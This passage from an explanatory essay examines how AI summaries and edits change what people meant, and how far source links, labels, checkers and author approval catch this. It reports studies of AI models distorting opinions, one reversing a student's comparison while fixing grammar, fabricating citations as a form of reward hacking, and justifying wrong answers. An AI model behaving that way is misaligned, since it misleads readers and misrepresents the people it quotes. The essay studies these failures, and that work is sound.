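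LLMs may have changed texts in different directions because the requests differed. Heavy chatbot users posed an open question and often got both sides, while the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study supplied an opinion and got a firmer case for it. LLMs added caution when asked for text that would survive peer review and removed it when asked for a news story. They may be making each text more typical of the kind of writing requested. This explanation is tentative because no study here compares all these requests using the same models and texts. If it is right, readers cannot correct for AI involvement by assuming that opinions are always weaker, or always stronger, than they look.

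### Summaries of many people's opinions

A summary of a public consultation must leave out most of what people wrote. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes the "opinion smoothing problem", in which a summary merges varied opinions into a single sentiment. For example, if half the residents of a street love a bus lane and the other half hate it, "residents had mixed feelings" might not describe any of them.

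*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 LLMs summarise them. A smaller model, trained on people's ratings of such summaries, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person's opinion. For two of the questions, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions each and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'.

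The summaries were less representative of people who said yes than of everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 points on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes life. When the researchers used software to pick out unusual opinions instead, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04, compared with at most 0.002 for opinions chosen at random.

These gaps are modest, and the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.48. The main comparisons are between LLMs, so they do not show whether a council clerk would do better. It is reasonable for a short summary to give common opinions more space, so some gap is to be expected.

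But the people who felt they were in a minority often held fairly ordinary opinions. Many expressed uncertainty, with phrases such as "I'm not sure", and the researchers think this made their contributions easier to overlook. The shop owner, who was frightened and undecided, is similar. If the council's system summarised 300 residents instead of one meeting, it might leave her out. Every sentence in the summary could still link to a source that supports it, so an auditor who checked those links would not discover the omission.

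## Whether readers can notice a changed meaning

Even if AI systems often change what people meant, links, names and labels might still protect readers by giving them the means to find out. For that to work, five things have to be true:

1. The text has a signal, and the signal is accurate.
2. The reader notices the signal.
3. The signal leads to the person's original words.
4. The reader compares those words with the text.
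5. The comparison reveals the change.

The reader will discover the distortion if all five conditions hold, but otherwise will have to discover it some other way, such as by having attended the meeting.

### Where the argument holds

The first premise is mostly sound. Links from leading AI systems usually open real pages on the right topic, and the names they give are usually right. However, misquotation is common enough to matter.

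It is less certain that readers notice the signals. A name in the middle of a sentence is hard to miss, but more than half the participants in a Trusting News experiment missed a notice that appeared under the cursor. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), some participants answered wrongly when researchers asked whether their search page had included an AI summary. The summary's label was in small type. One participant wrote in afterwards that they had answered "no" by mistake because they had been concentrating on other things.

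Readers can check a text against the original words if it links to verbatim minutes, but a link to a news report may give them only a reporter's paraphrase. If the text names a person, readers can ask that person, who may not reply. An AI label doesn't identify a source, so it can't help readers find the original words unless the text also has a link or a name.

The evidence against the fourth premise is strong, since Pew's browsing records show people clicking the sources of AI answers on only about 1% of visits. Researchers have hardly tested the fifth premise. Dermatologists using CORA often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one, which suggests people can look at a source and still misjudge what it supports.

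### The bus-lane summary, step by step

A councillor would probably see the signals on the council's summary, and the link leads to the minutes. But to notice the changed meaning, the councillor would still have to open the minutes, find the shop owner among the other speakers, and see that the summary leaves out her "might" and her fear.

Suppose that 10% of readers open the source, 60% of those find the passage, and 50% of those notice the shift. The share of all readers who notice is then

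0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.03, or 3%.

These numbers are illustrations, not measurements. They do show which improvements would matter most:

| Change to the example | Readers who notice |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Everyone who opens the source finds the passage | 5% |
| Everyone who finds the passage notices the shift | 6% |
| Everyone opens the source | 30% |
| Only 1% open the source | 0.3% |

The 30% is probably too high even within the example. Readers who open sources without prompting are likely to be more careful than the rest, so the others would find and notice less if they had to look. Even if everyone opened the minutes, most readers would still miss the change.

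### Tests with the original in hand

The closest thing to a direct test is a small experiment in *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024), which gave 20 people doctors' notes about patients with heart disease and GPT-4 summaries of those notes. In one part, the summaries contained real GPT-4 errors that contradicted the note or went beyond it. To answer the questions correctly, participants had to notice and resolve the disagreement. They also had to select every correct option out of five, so a random guess would succeed about 3% of the time.

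| | Ordinary display | Phrases linked to passages in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summary with errors | 12.5% (5 of 40) | 70% (28 of 40) |
| Correct answers, accurate summary | 75% | 90% |
| Average time, summary with errors | 2.9 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

Readers can therefore miss a change even when they have the original available. The notes weren't simply too hard to read, because the same people did well with accurate summaries. They also didn't realize how badly they were doing, as their confidence was not detectably lower with the ordinary display than with the linked one.

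The 12.5% is still a poor estimate for the bus-lane case. It may be too low because the questions about faulty summaries were deliberately tricky, partly correct answers counted as wrong, and the notes were full of medical terms, whereas anyone can understand "might". But it may also be too high, because people taking a test probably read more closely than a councillor does between meetings, and a missing "might" is easier to overlook than a contradiction about treatment. If 12.5% did apply to everyone who opened the minutes, the share of readers who notice would fall from 3% to about 1%.

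In other studies, people judge summaries but are not tested on whether they can spot a distortion. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated how well an AI summary represented it. But the LLMs had summarised other people's opinions, so a low rating might mean only that nobody else had made the same point. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), 71% of 275 Australians thought that an AI summary of a medical consultation captured the key issues better than a human one, but a reader could well prefer a summary that had dropped an important qualification.

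There seems to be no comparable experiment on altered quotations, bylines or AI labels. To test quotations, researchers could record interviews about a local proposal and write two summaries of each, one quoting the speaker exactly and the other changing one word of the quotation, such as "might" to "will". The speaker would confirm that the change altered their meaning. Each reader would get one of the two summaries at random, with no source, a link to the whole transcript, or the original passage beside it.

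Researchers would do better to ask readers how strongly the speaker supports the proposal, because they could compare the answers with the speaker's own. Asking whether anything was wrong would put readers on their guard. If readers of the altered version overestimated the support just as much with a link as without one, the link would not have protected them. Adding an AI label or a byline to some of the summaries would test those signals in the same way.

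In a second stage, researchers could then tell readers to check the source and ask them whether the summary was faithful. This would separate readers who missed a distortion because they never checked from those who checked and still missed it. Some summaries would have to be faithful, since otherwise a reader who called every summary distorted would always be right. With one judgement per reader, about 350 readers in each group would usually be enough to tell a detection rate of 30% from one of 40%.

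### An essay with no public original

The councillor can at least check the minutes. Suppose the shop owner later writes a personal essay for the local newspaper and asks a chatbot to improve it. Her draft reads, "I lie awake doing sums, and some nights I think the lane might even help." The published version reads, "Although the uncertainty has been challenging, I have come to see the lane as an opportunity."

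Her byline is accurate. The newspaper could add an accurate AI label and link to the council's plans for the lane, but it can't link to the draft, which exists only on her laptop. The essay is about her own experience and opinion, so there is no other source to cite. A reader who wanted to check the sentence would have to ask her.

Readers are unlikely to discount such a text on their own. In one of the follow-ups by Röttger and colleagues, 7,996 people gave their views on political proposals before and after reading paragraphs about them. AI-assisted paragraphs moved their views 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs written without AI. The difference was 2.9 points where AI had most changed how the writer came across, and undetectable where it had changed this least. Better writing may explain both this and the extra trust in AI-assisted writers, but there is no sign that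 readers became warier as the changes grew.

Without the draft, a reader can only look for traces of AI in the prose.

### Who can recognise AI text

Early studies found that most people could not tell AI-written text from human writing, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises several of them. In six experiments with 4,600 people, accuracy at recognising AI-written self-descriptions was 50–52%, about the same as guessing. Training raised accuracy on text from GPT-3, a model from 2020, to only about 55%. With poetry, readers did slightly worse than guessing and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), people use unreliable rules, such as taking personal pronouns as a sign of a human author. By that rule, the shop owner's essay would seem human-written, because it still says "I" after the edit.

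Most of this work concerned text that AI had written from scratch. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) instead had AI revise posts written by people. They used six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 3, a small Google model, revise each one under four instructions. Each of 214 participants rated one original post and three revised ones, then judged whether a person had written each post without AI. They were right 49% of the time, wrong 38% of the time and undecided the rest of the time.

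The figures from Joos and colleagues suggest that readers have a weak ability to detect AI revisions, although the researchers conclude that readers cannot detect them. Excluding undecided answers, participants attributed 50% of the revised posts to AI, but only 25% of the originals. The odds that AI had revised a post therefore doubled when a participant attributed it to AI, though the exact ratio is uncertain because there were only six original posts. Overall accuracy was low because participants tended to assume a human author, while AI had revised three quarters of the posts they saw.

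Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, also conclude that people cannot recognise AI text, in this case news by older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Their evidence is weak because about 98% of the items came from AI, which leaves very few human ones for comparison. The reported figures are also inconsistent. The paper counts 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people who each made at least five, but that many people would have made at least 5,270.

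Some people are far better than average. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to read 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o:

| | Four people who did not use LLMs for writing | Five people who often did |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles recognised | 57% | 93% |
| Human articles mistaken for AI | 52% | 3% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 4.0 | 4.4 |

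Over five rounds with different models and attempts to disguise the AI text, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong on only one of 300 articles. They knew which words and phrases AI overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". The other four readers were suspicious of any fancy word or neutral tone, and were nearly as confident.

The sample was only five people, chosen partly for their skill. After one frequent user did almost perfectly, the researchers recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. The skill can also fail on a new model. One of the five recognised at least 87% of the AI articles in the first three rounds, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's newer o1-pro, and none when that model had instructions to sound human. Current models are newer than o1-pro, and the AI articles were not edits of a person's draft. van Nuenen cites research showing that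 detection software, too, does worse on human writing that AI has revised.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that people who used LLMs more often were no better at recognising their output. That finding covers LLM use of any kind, so it may be compatible with Russell and colleagues' result. Some people who did badly in their experiment also used LLMs, but not for writing. People may learn what AI prose looks like by spending hours editing it, but not by asking a chatbot for recipes.

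### Why recognising AI is not enough

A reader who recognised AI text every time would know only what an accurate AI label states, and the text could still be either faithful or distorted:

| | Faithful | Distorted |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote or edited it | An edit that corrects the shop owner's spelling and keeps her "might" | The council's summary |
| A person wrote it | A careful clerk's summary of the same meeting | Papers that cited the 1980 letter on addiction without its context |

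Readers who treat an AI style as a sign of distortion will doubt the corrected spelling and trust the papers about addiction.

In an experiment by Joos and colleagues, one instruction told the model to add an idea that the original post did not contain. Participants recognised 49% of these posts as AI-altered, the highest share for any instruction, compared with 39% of posts that the model had only been told to "refine". Yet they had earlier rated the posts with the added idea about 0.2 points more trustworthy, on a five-point scale, than the merely refined ones. The added idea probably didn't cause the higher rating, since posts refined "to fit LinkedIn" gained almost as much trust. But it didn't put readers off, and they had no way of telling which idea the model had added.

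The Australians who compared medical summaries were also poor at identifying the AI one; only 54% chose correctly. Most of those who did still thought it captured the key issues better.

Readers who know that AI wrote a message may doubt its sincerity without finding anything wrong with it. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* describes an experiment in which such readers gave lower ratings for how accurately the message reflected the sender's true feelings. Readers who knew nothing about the source assumed that as much mental effort had gone into the message as readers who knew that a person had written it. Readers could not see what the sender felt, so they judged how faithful the message was by who or what they believed had written it.

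### The author as checker

Perhaps authors should make the comparison if readers cannot. For the essay, the shop owner is clearly better placed than any reader to do this, because she has her draft, knows what she meant, and sees the edit first.

People catch some problems when they edit AI drafts written for them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. They had supplied the details themselves, and reported correcting factual content in about 31% of the drafts. They also changed the wording. One replaced "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" with "an amazing man". The editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, as measured by software that compares writing styles.

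The participants considered the edited drafts as true to their style as texts they had written alone, but the software still placed the drafts closer to AI writing. The software may count features that people don't care about, and it compared vows with texts of other kinds. It also measured style, not meaning, so a writer could have kept the AI's phrasing without changing any of their own opinions.

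Röttger and colleagues' study is more relevant to meaning because its writers were stating political opinions. The writers left most AI versions unedited, and their edits were usually small. One possible reason is that they didn't know what to look for. In a follow-up, 669 writers did the same task, and some first had to acknowledge a warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI version or preferred it to their own.

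Röttger and colleagues infer that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers accept these changes. Writers may instead tolerate seeming more extreme in order to seem clearer. However, a general warning doesn't show which sentence changed, so a writer could believe the warning and still see nothing wrong with the paragraph.

*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) points out that a change is especially hard to see once the earlier version is gone, because the person has to compare the new version with a memory. Experiments on "choice blindness" show how unreliable that comparison can be. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick survey form that reversed people's answers to moral questions moments after they gave them. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first stated.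 In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) secretly altered people's answers on political issues during a Swedish election, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes.

The effect also occurs with AI text. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected. They failed to report the swap 91% of the time. One participant praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

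These experiments probably overstate how much an author would miss. Ticking a box or choosing between two strangers' texts leaves a weaker memory than writing a paragraph. The participants also had no reason to expect a trick, while someone who asks for an edit knows the text will change and can keep the draft. People may also have some awareness of changes they don't detect. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident about altered answers even when they did not notice the alteration.

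An author's opinion can also shift during the writing, which makes it a poor standard for checking the result. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which participants wrote about social issues with an AI system whose suggested continuations favoured one side. Their views moved towards the AI system's position, both in their texts and in a survey afterwards, and most were unaware of the bias. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), an interview study of 19 people, writers felt in control even as they accepted suggestions that brought new topics and framings into their texts. An author whose opinion has shifted in this way could compare the final text with her current opinion and find that they match.

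Some authors also lack the means to judge an edit, and they may be the ones who most need help with their wording. In *Design Opportunities for Explainable AI Paraphrasing Tools* (2024), six non-native English speakers had difficulty accepting AI paraphrases because they were unsure of the nuance and tone. Five mentioned translating the suggestions back into their first language to check them. Translation could reveal a reversed conclusion, but it might hide a small change of tone.

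A specific question can make an author look again. In *Are We On Track?* (2025), 15 people tried AI tools that tracked the goals of their meetings. Six at first believed that the goals one tool had generated matched their own, and found discrepancies only when the researchers questioned them further. Asking the shop owner "Do you back the lane, or might you?" would probably help her more than asking her to approve her essay as a whole.

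The council can publish its summary without asking her anything or showing her the text. The clerk who approves the summary can compare it with the minutes, but did not choose the words "might" and "frightened" and may not see why they matter.

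## Designs and rules that keep the original words in view

Putting the shop owner's own words next to the bus-lane summary would make it easier for her, the clerk and the councillors to check. Some designs show the reader the original. Others have software compare it with the new text, or leave the comparison to the author or the person quoted, and each approach catches different errors.

### Source passages beside the statement

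ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM attach citations to individual statements and list the source documents in a side panel. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that readers must still decide whether the source supports the statement, and that nothing directs them to the statements most likely to be wrong.

Showing the source passage saves the reader from opening the document and finding the right place. In the earlier invented example, only 3% of readers noticed the change to the shop owner's remark. Suppose the original remark appeared beside the summary. If one reader in five read it and half of those noticed the change, the share would rise to 10%. Readers seem to prefer a quick look. The students Ouyang and Narechania observed consistently hovered over references more often than they clicked them.

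*To Believe or Not To Believe* tested the effect of showing people passages from the source. Each of 162 Americans judged 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. A third of the participants could open the full article, a third saw its three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation by another AI system. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they are calculated from the reported averages.

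| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Judgements that were correct | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Trust in the AI answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they made different kinds of mistakes. People who read the AI explanation accepted nearly every answer, so they did well on the right answers but missed most of the wrong ones. People who saw passages worked faster than those with the full article and caught at least as many errors, but they also rejected more right answers.

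The experiment put AI explanations at a disadvantage. Participants read that "a different AI will check the answer", but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer, right or wrong. An AI told to check the answer might do less harm. The errors were also easier to spot than in the bus-lane case, because they were invented facts, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada. The researchers excluded people who mostly ignored the supporting information, so the results don't show how many readers would look at a passage without being asked.

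A display can also show the wrong passage. The researchers used the AI's answer as the query for BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. A search of the minutes for "backs the bus lane while noting concerns about trade" would find remarks about the bus lane. If the shop owner said a few minutes later that she was frightened for her shop, the display might leave that out, because her sentence would share almost no words with the summary. Passages also seemed to work less well for answers that were lists or summaries. Accuracy on those was highest with the full article, though its lead over passages could be due to chance.

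Highlighting part of a passage carries the same risk. *HoT* (2025), which has LLMs highlight the facts they rely on, cites earlier research in which good highlights saved readers time and poor ones made them less accurate. The strongest result for this kind of design still comes from a small experiment by Kambhamettu and colleagues, in which linking phrases to passages in doctors' notes helped readers deal with faulty summaries. Warren and colleagues consider it an open question how best to present sources.

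Even with a good display, at 33 seconds a statement, a reader would need 55 minutes to check a report with 100 statements, compared with 76 minutes using the full articles.

### Matching quotations against the source

Software can check a quotation without a reader's help. It takes the text between quotation marks and searches the source for the same sequence of words, ignoring trivial differences such as curly and straight apostrophes. Suppose the minutes record the shop owner as saying, "I might back the bus lane, but I'm frightened for my shop." The table shows the results an exact-match check would give for five versions of this quotation.

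| The summary | Result of the check | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| She said, "I might back the bus lane, but I'm frightened for my shop." | Match | Yes |
| She said, "I will back the bus lane." | No match | No |
| She would "back the bus lane". | Match | No |
| A councillor said, "I'm frightened for my shop." | Match | No |
| She backs the bus lane while noting concerns about trade. | Nothing to check | No |

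The check catches the altered quotation. It passes the selective one because "back the bus lane" does appear in the minutes, and it passes the wrong speaker unless the software also compares names. It doesn't cover the paraphrase, which has no quotation marks.

An exact-match check would have stopped Perplexity's version of Sharon Graham's sentence, since the BBC article it cited doesn't contain those words. It would not have helped where the published source was wrong, and it would raise false alarms over translated quotations and legitimate cuts. Accepting near matches might reduce those false alarms, but it could also let through changes in meaning. The shop owner's sentence has 12 words, so a version that changes "might" to "will" still matches 92% of them and would pass a threshold of 90%. In a longer quotation, a one-word change that reverses the meaning would lower the percentage even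 less.

A stricter rule is to require an exact passage for every claim, including paraphrases. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) applied this rule to its own text. Each figure cited from an outside source needed a verbatim quotation and its location, and software blocked publication until every claim had one. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed. A source contradicted one, and the other four were broader than the evidence. Nobody had noticed that the draft also credited the same figure to two different groups in an experiment.

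Fifteen claims are too few to estimate how often careful writers overstate their sources. The result is still useful because four of the five failures were overstatements, which a search for invented references misses. The method works by making a person or software put the claim and the passage side by side, though somebody must still judge whether the passage supports the claim.

### Software that judges support

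Developers increasingly use an LLM to judge whether a cited source supports a claim. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) checks separately whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. It treats any single checker's verdict on support as uncertain, because that judgement is hard even for strong models.

Checking whether a cited work exists can be difficult. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic verification agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because the software could not distinguish works that don't exist from works missing from its databases. The researchers therefore sent 31,980 doubtful citations to an LLM that could search the web. They did not recheck the citations that the first stage had classified as real, a shortcut that had worked on earlier data but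 failed on the new collection.

They also had to define a fake citation. They counted a real work with the wrong year as real, but a real title with another work's authors as fabricated. Another tool could reasonably use a different definition and report a different rate.

A checker can catch fake references by flagging everything. When Xu and colleagues had LLMs judge references for *GhostCite*, only Baidu's ERNIE beat guessing, with 56% accuracy. It flagged all 50 invalid references, but also 44 of the 50 valid ones. The results in *LegalCiteBench* (2026) are more encouraging for LLMs as auditors. Even the best model scored near zero at producing legal citations, but scores for finding errors in them were much higher. Part of that gap may come from the marking scheme, because a model that claimed to find an error in every paragraph and never corrected one would still earn two points out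 of five each time.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight LLM judges on whether sources support the claims that cite them, using 624 claim-source pairs. One claim described a Taylor series, a way of approximating a mathematical function, as a finite sum. The cited textbook defines it as an infinite sum, so the claim fails because of a single word. That is encouraging for subtle errors, but "finite" contradicts "infinite" more plainly than "backs" contradicts "might back".

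The reference answers in this test came from a panel of six LLMs, which disagreed among themselves on 115 decisions about support and 263 about relevance. A judge can therefore score well by agreeing with other LLMs, even when they all miss the same error. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports that Qian and colleagues found that citation judges accept claims the passage does not warrant, and that other recent work found that the ranking of citation checkers changes with the definition of an error. The paper gives a judge credit only if its stated reason is right, because a judge can easily flag a claim for the wrong reason. For example, a checker might flag the bus-lane summary because the word "trade" is not in the minutes, and a clerk who replaced that word would think the problem was solved.

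What a "verified" mark is worth depends on which errors the checker catches. Suppose a council has 900 faithful summaries and 100 distorted ones, and the checker wrongly flags 10% of the faithful ones:

| Distorted summaries flagged | Share of flagged summaries that are distorted | Share of "verified" summaries that are distorted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 18% | 9.0% |

Without a checker, 10% of the summaries are distorted. A checker that is good at catching invented facts but misses four out of five changes in meaning lowers that share only to 9%. Readers cannot tell from the mark which kind of checker produced it.

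A "verified" mark could leave readers worse off. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, participants missed about 26% of the wrong answers when they had the full article and about 60% when they had a reassuring AI explanation instead. If a mark had the same effect, the checker would have to remove more than half of the errors beforehand to compensate. The effect may be smaller, since the explanation was written to persuade and a mark gives no argument. A safer design would use the checker to flag doubtful sentences, show the source passage beside each one, and leave the rest unmarked. Readers might still take the absence of a warning as approval.

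### Tracked changes and the author's approval

An author who has AI edit a draft can keep both versions and have software mark every difference. The editor on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI, similarly lets an AI agent with permission to comment suggest edits, which the author accepts or rejects one by one. An agent with permission to edit changes the text directly.

With tracked changes, authors don't have to compare the edited text with their original from memory, which people did badly in the experiments on choice blindness. The shop owner would see "some nights I think the lane might even help" crossed out above "I have come to see the lane as an opportunity", so she would not have to remember that she had written "might".

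But software marks a harmless comma and a lost "might" in the same way. The marks also help less as the edit gets heavier, because when everything on a page has changed, the reader simply has two texts to read. Checking the more than 4,000 tracked changes in Rosenbaum's book at five seconds each would take over five and a half hours. If someone gives a chatbot only a few bullet points, there is no draft to compare with the result.

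Readers would benefit from seeing the changes too, but publishing a draft can expose what its author decided to leave out. The shop owner's draft might mention her debts or name a neighbour. The newspaper could ask to compare the versions privately, or print only the original of a disputed sentence. Both options protect her better than publishing the whole draft, but they require readers to trust the newspaper's editor.

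An author's approval doesn't involve the reader, and it shows only that a person accepted the text, not that they read it closely or understood the changes. Even an attentive author can approve a text and later change their mind. One LessWrong member reported dictating a long series of posts, having Claude clean up the transcripts, and noticing no points added or lost. On re-reading the posts later, the member found them "basically useless" and replaced almost every sentence. The member mainly blamed the dictation, which was too sparse for other readers. A LessWrong moderator said they were surprised by how badly people judge whether they stand behind AI-edited text as if they had written it. Another member replied that purely human writing doesn't always meet that standard either.

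A statement of approval is also easy to produce. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, asked authors to disclose AI writing. Its moderators found that some low-effort AI posts opened with a claim that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text. Other authors disclosed uses that the rules did not cover, such as research.

Asking the person quoted to approve the sentence is a stronger safeguard, because the shop owner knows what she meant and has no reason to overrate the council's summary. But it takes time, some people will not reply, and a politician could use it to withdraw an embarrassing remark. The council could limit that last risk by asking speakers only whether the sentence is accurate, not whether to publish it.

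### Marking the passages that AI wrote

Some organisations ask authors to mark AI-written passages instead of labelling a whole text. LessWrong requires them to put AI output in a separate block labelled with the model's name. Its moderators reason that readers take a post as evidence of what its author believes, and that an author asked "why are you so confident?" about a sentence may realise that they didn't write it. The *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* of web-platform-tests, a shared collection of tests for web browsers, requires contributors to label AI text in discussions and put it in a collapsible section, separate from the main text that people write.

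Marking shows readers which words came from AI, and so where the author may not be speaking, but it doesn't show which words AI removed. If a clerk wrote the bus-lane summary and an AI tool changed "might back" to "backs", a perfect marking system would highlight "backs" and leave no trace of "might". LessWrong wouldn't require a mark at all, because its moderators allow light edits to scattered sentences and require marking only when AI rewrites several in a row. That limit is sensible for a forum, since marking every corrected word would make posts unreadable, but it leaves unmarked the one-word changes that can matter more than a new paragraph.

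Readers may also miss the marks. LessWrong's block initially differed from ordinary text mainly in its typeface, and several members complained they could barely see it. Some thought it covered only a single sentence or paragraph. One member who read posts through another program said it did not display the marking. These comments came from people who chose to write in, so they don't show how many readers were confused, but the faults are easy to confirm.

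The EA Forum no longer relies on authors to disclose their use of AI. Since 3 July 2026, it has run posts through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and used the results to label posts "partly", "mostly" or almost entirely AI-written. Authors can dispute a label. The moderators call Pangram "remarkably accurate" but give no error rate, and they set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label. The change makes under-reporting harder. It also replaces an untestable claim about the author's endorsement with an estimate of who chose the words, so a post in the author's own words that repeats an AI system's mistaken research would get no label.

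An earlier LessWrong rule required authors who quoted AI output as an example to state which model produced it and how they had prompted it, which lets a reader try the same prompt. Another earlier rule suggested spending at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text. Taking that time makes errors less likely, but a reader cannot tell whether the author did so.

### What developers tell their models to do

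AI developers could prevent some distortion so that readers don't have to find it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave.

Anthropic trains its models on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a statement of values that asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes and to express no more or less confidence than it has. An invented reference in a factual answer would break these rules. Claude must also avoid creating false impressions through "selective emphasis" or technically true statements, as the bus-lane summary does.

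Anthropic writes that someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. If Claude followed this, it would smooth the shop owner's sentences and leave her doubts in.

The rules on honesty apply only when Claude speaks for itself. Under the constitution, writing a persuasive essay or playing a role is not lying, because both sides know that the words do not express Claude's views. Ghostwriting is therefore generally acceptable, but its readers are not part of that understanding and may take the words as the named person's own. Anthropic handles such cases through separate rules on avoiding harm, under which Claude should not help anyone make defamatory claims about real people. A mild misstatement of the shop owner's opinion would hardly be defamatory.

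OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The current version, which OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about their limits.

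*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a passage from the new version under which a model may help users reflect but should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A model makes this mistake if it turns the shop owner's hedged "might even help" into "I have come to see the lane as an opportunity." But the passage concerns the model's own user, and when the council asks for a summary, the council is the user and the shop owner only appears in the minutes.

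OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models do not always behave as described. OpenAI writes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude may fall short of its constitution.

In tests, their models sometimes complied and sometimes failed. Claude Haiku reversed a student's comparison while editing for grammar, but when Liao and colleagues asked models only to polish a text, the models added no unsupported qualifications. Those tests came before or soon after the October version of the Model Spec and covered different models and texts, so they can't show whether a published rule changed anything. To find out, researchers would have to give the same drafts and the same request to models trained before and after a rule changed,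 then ask the writers which edits they would have refused.
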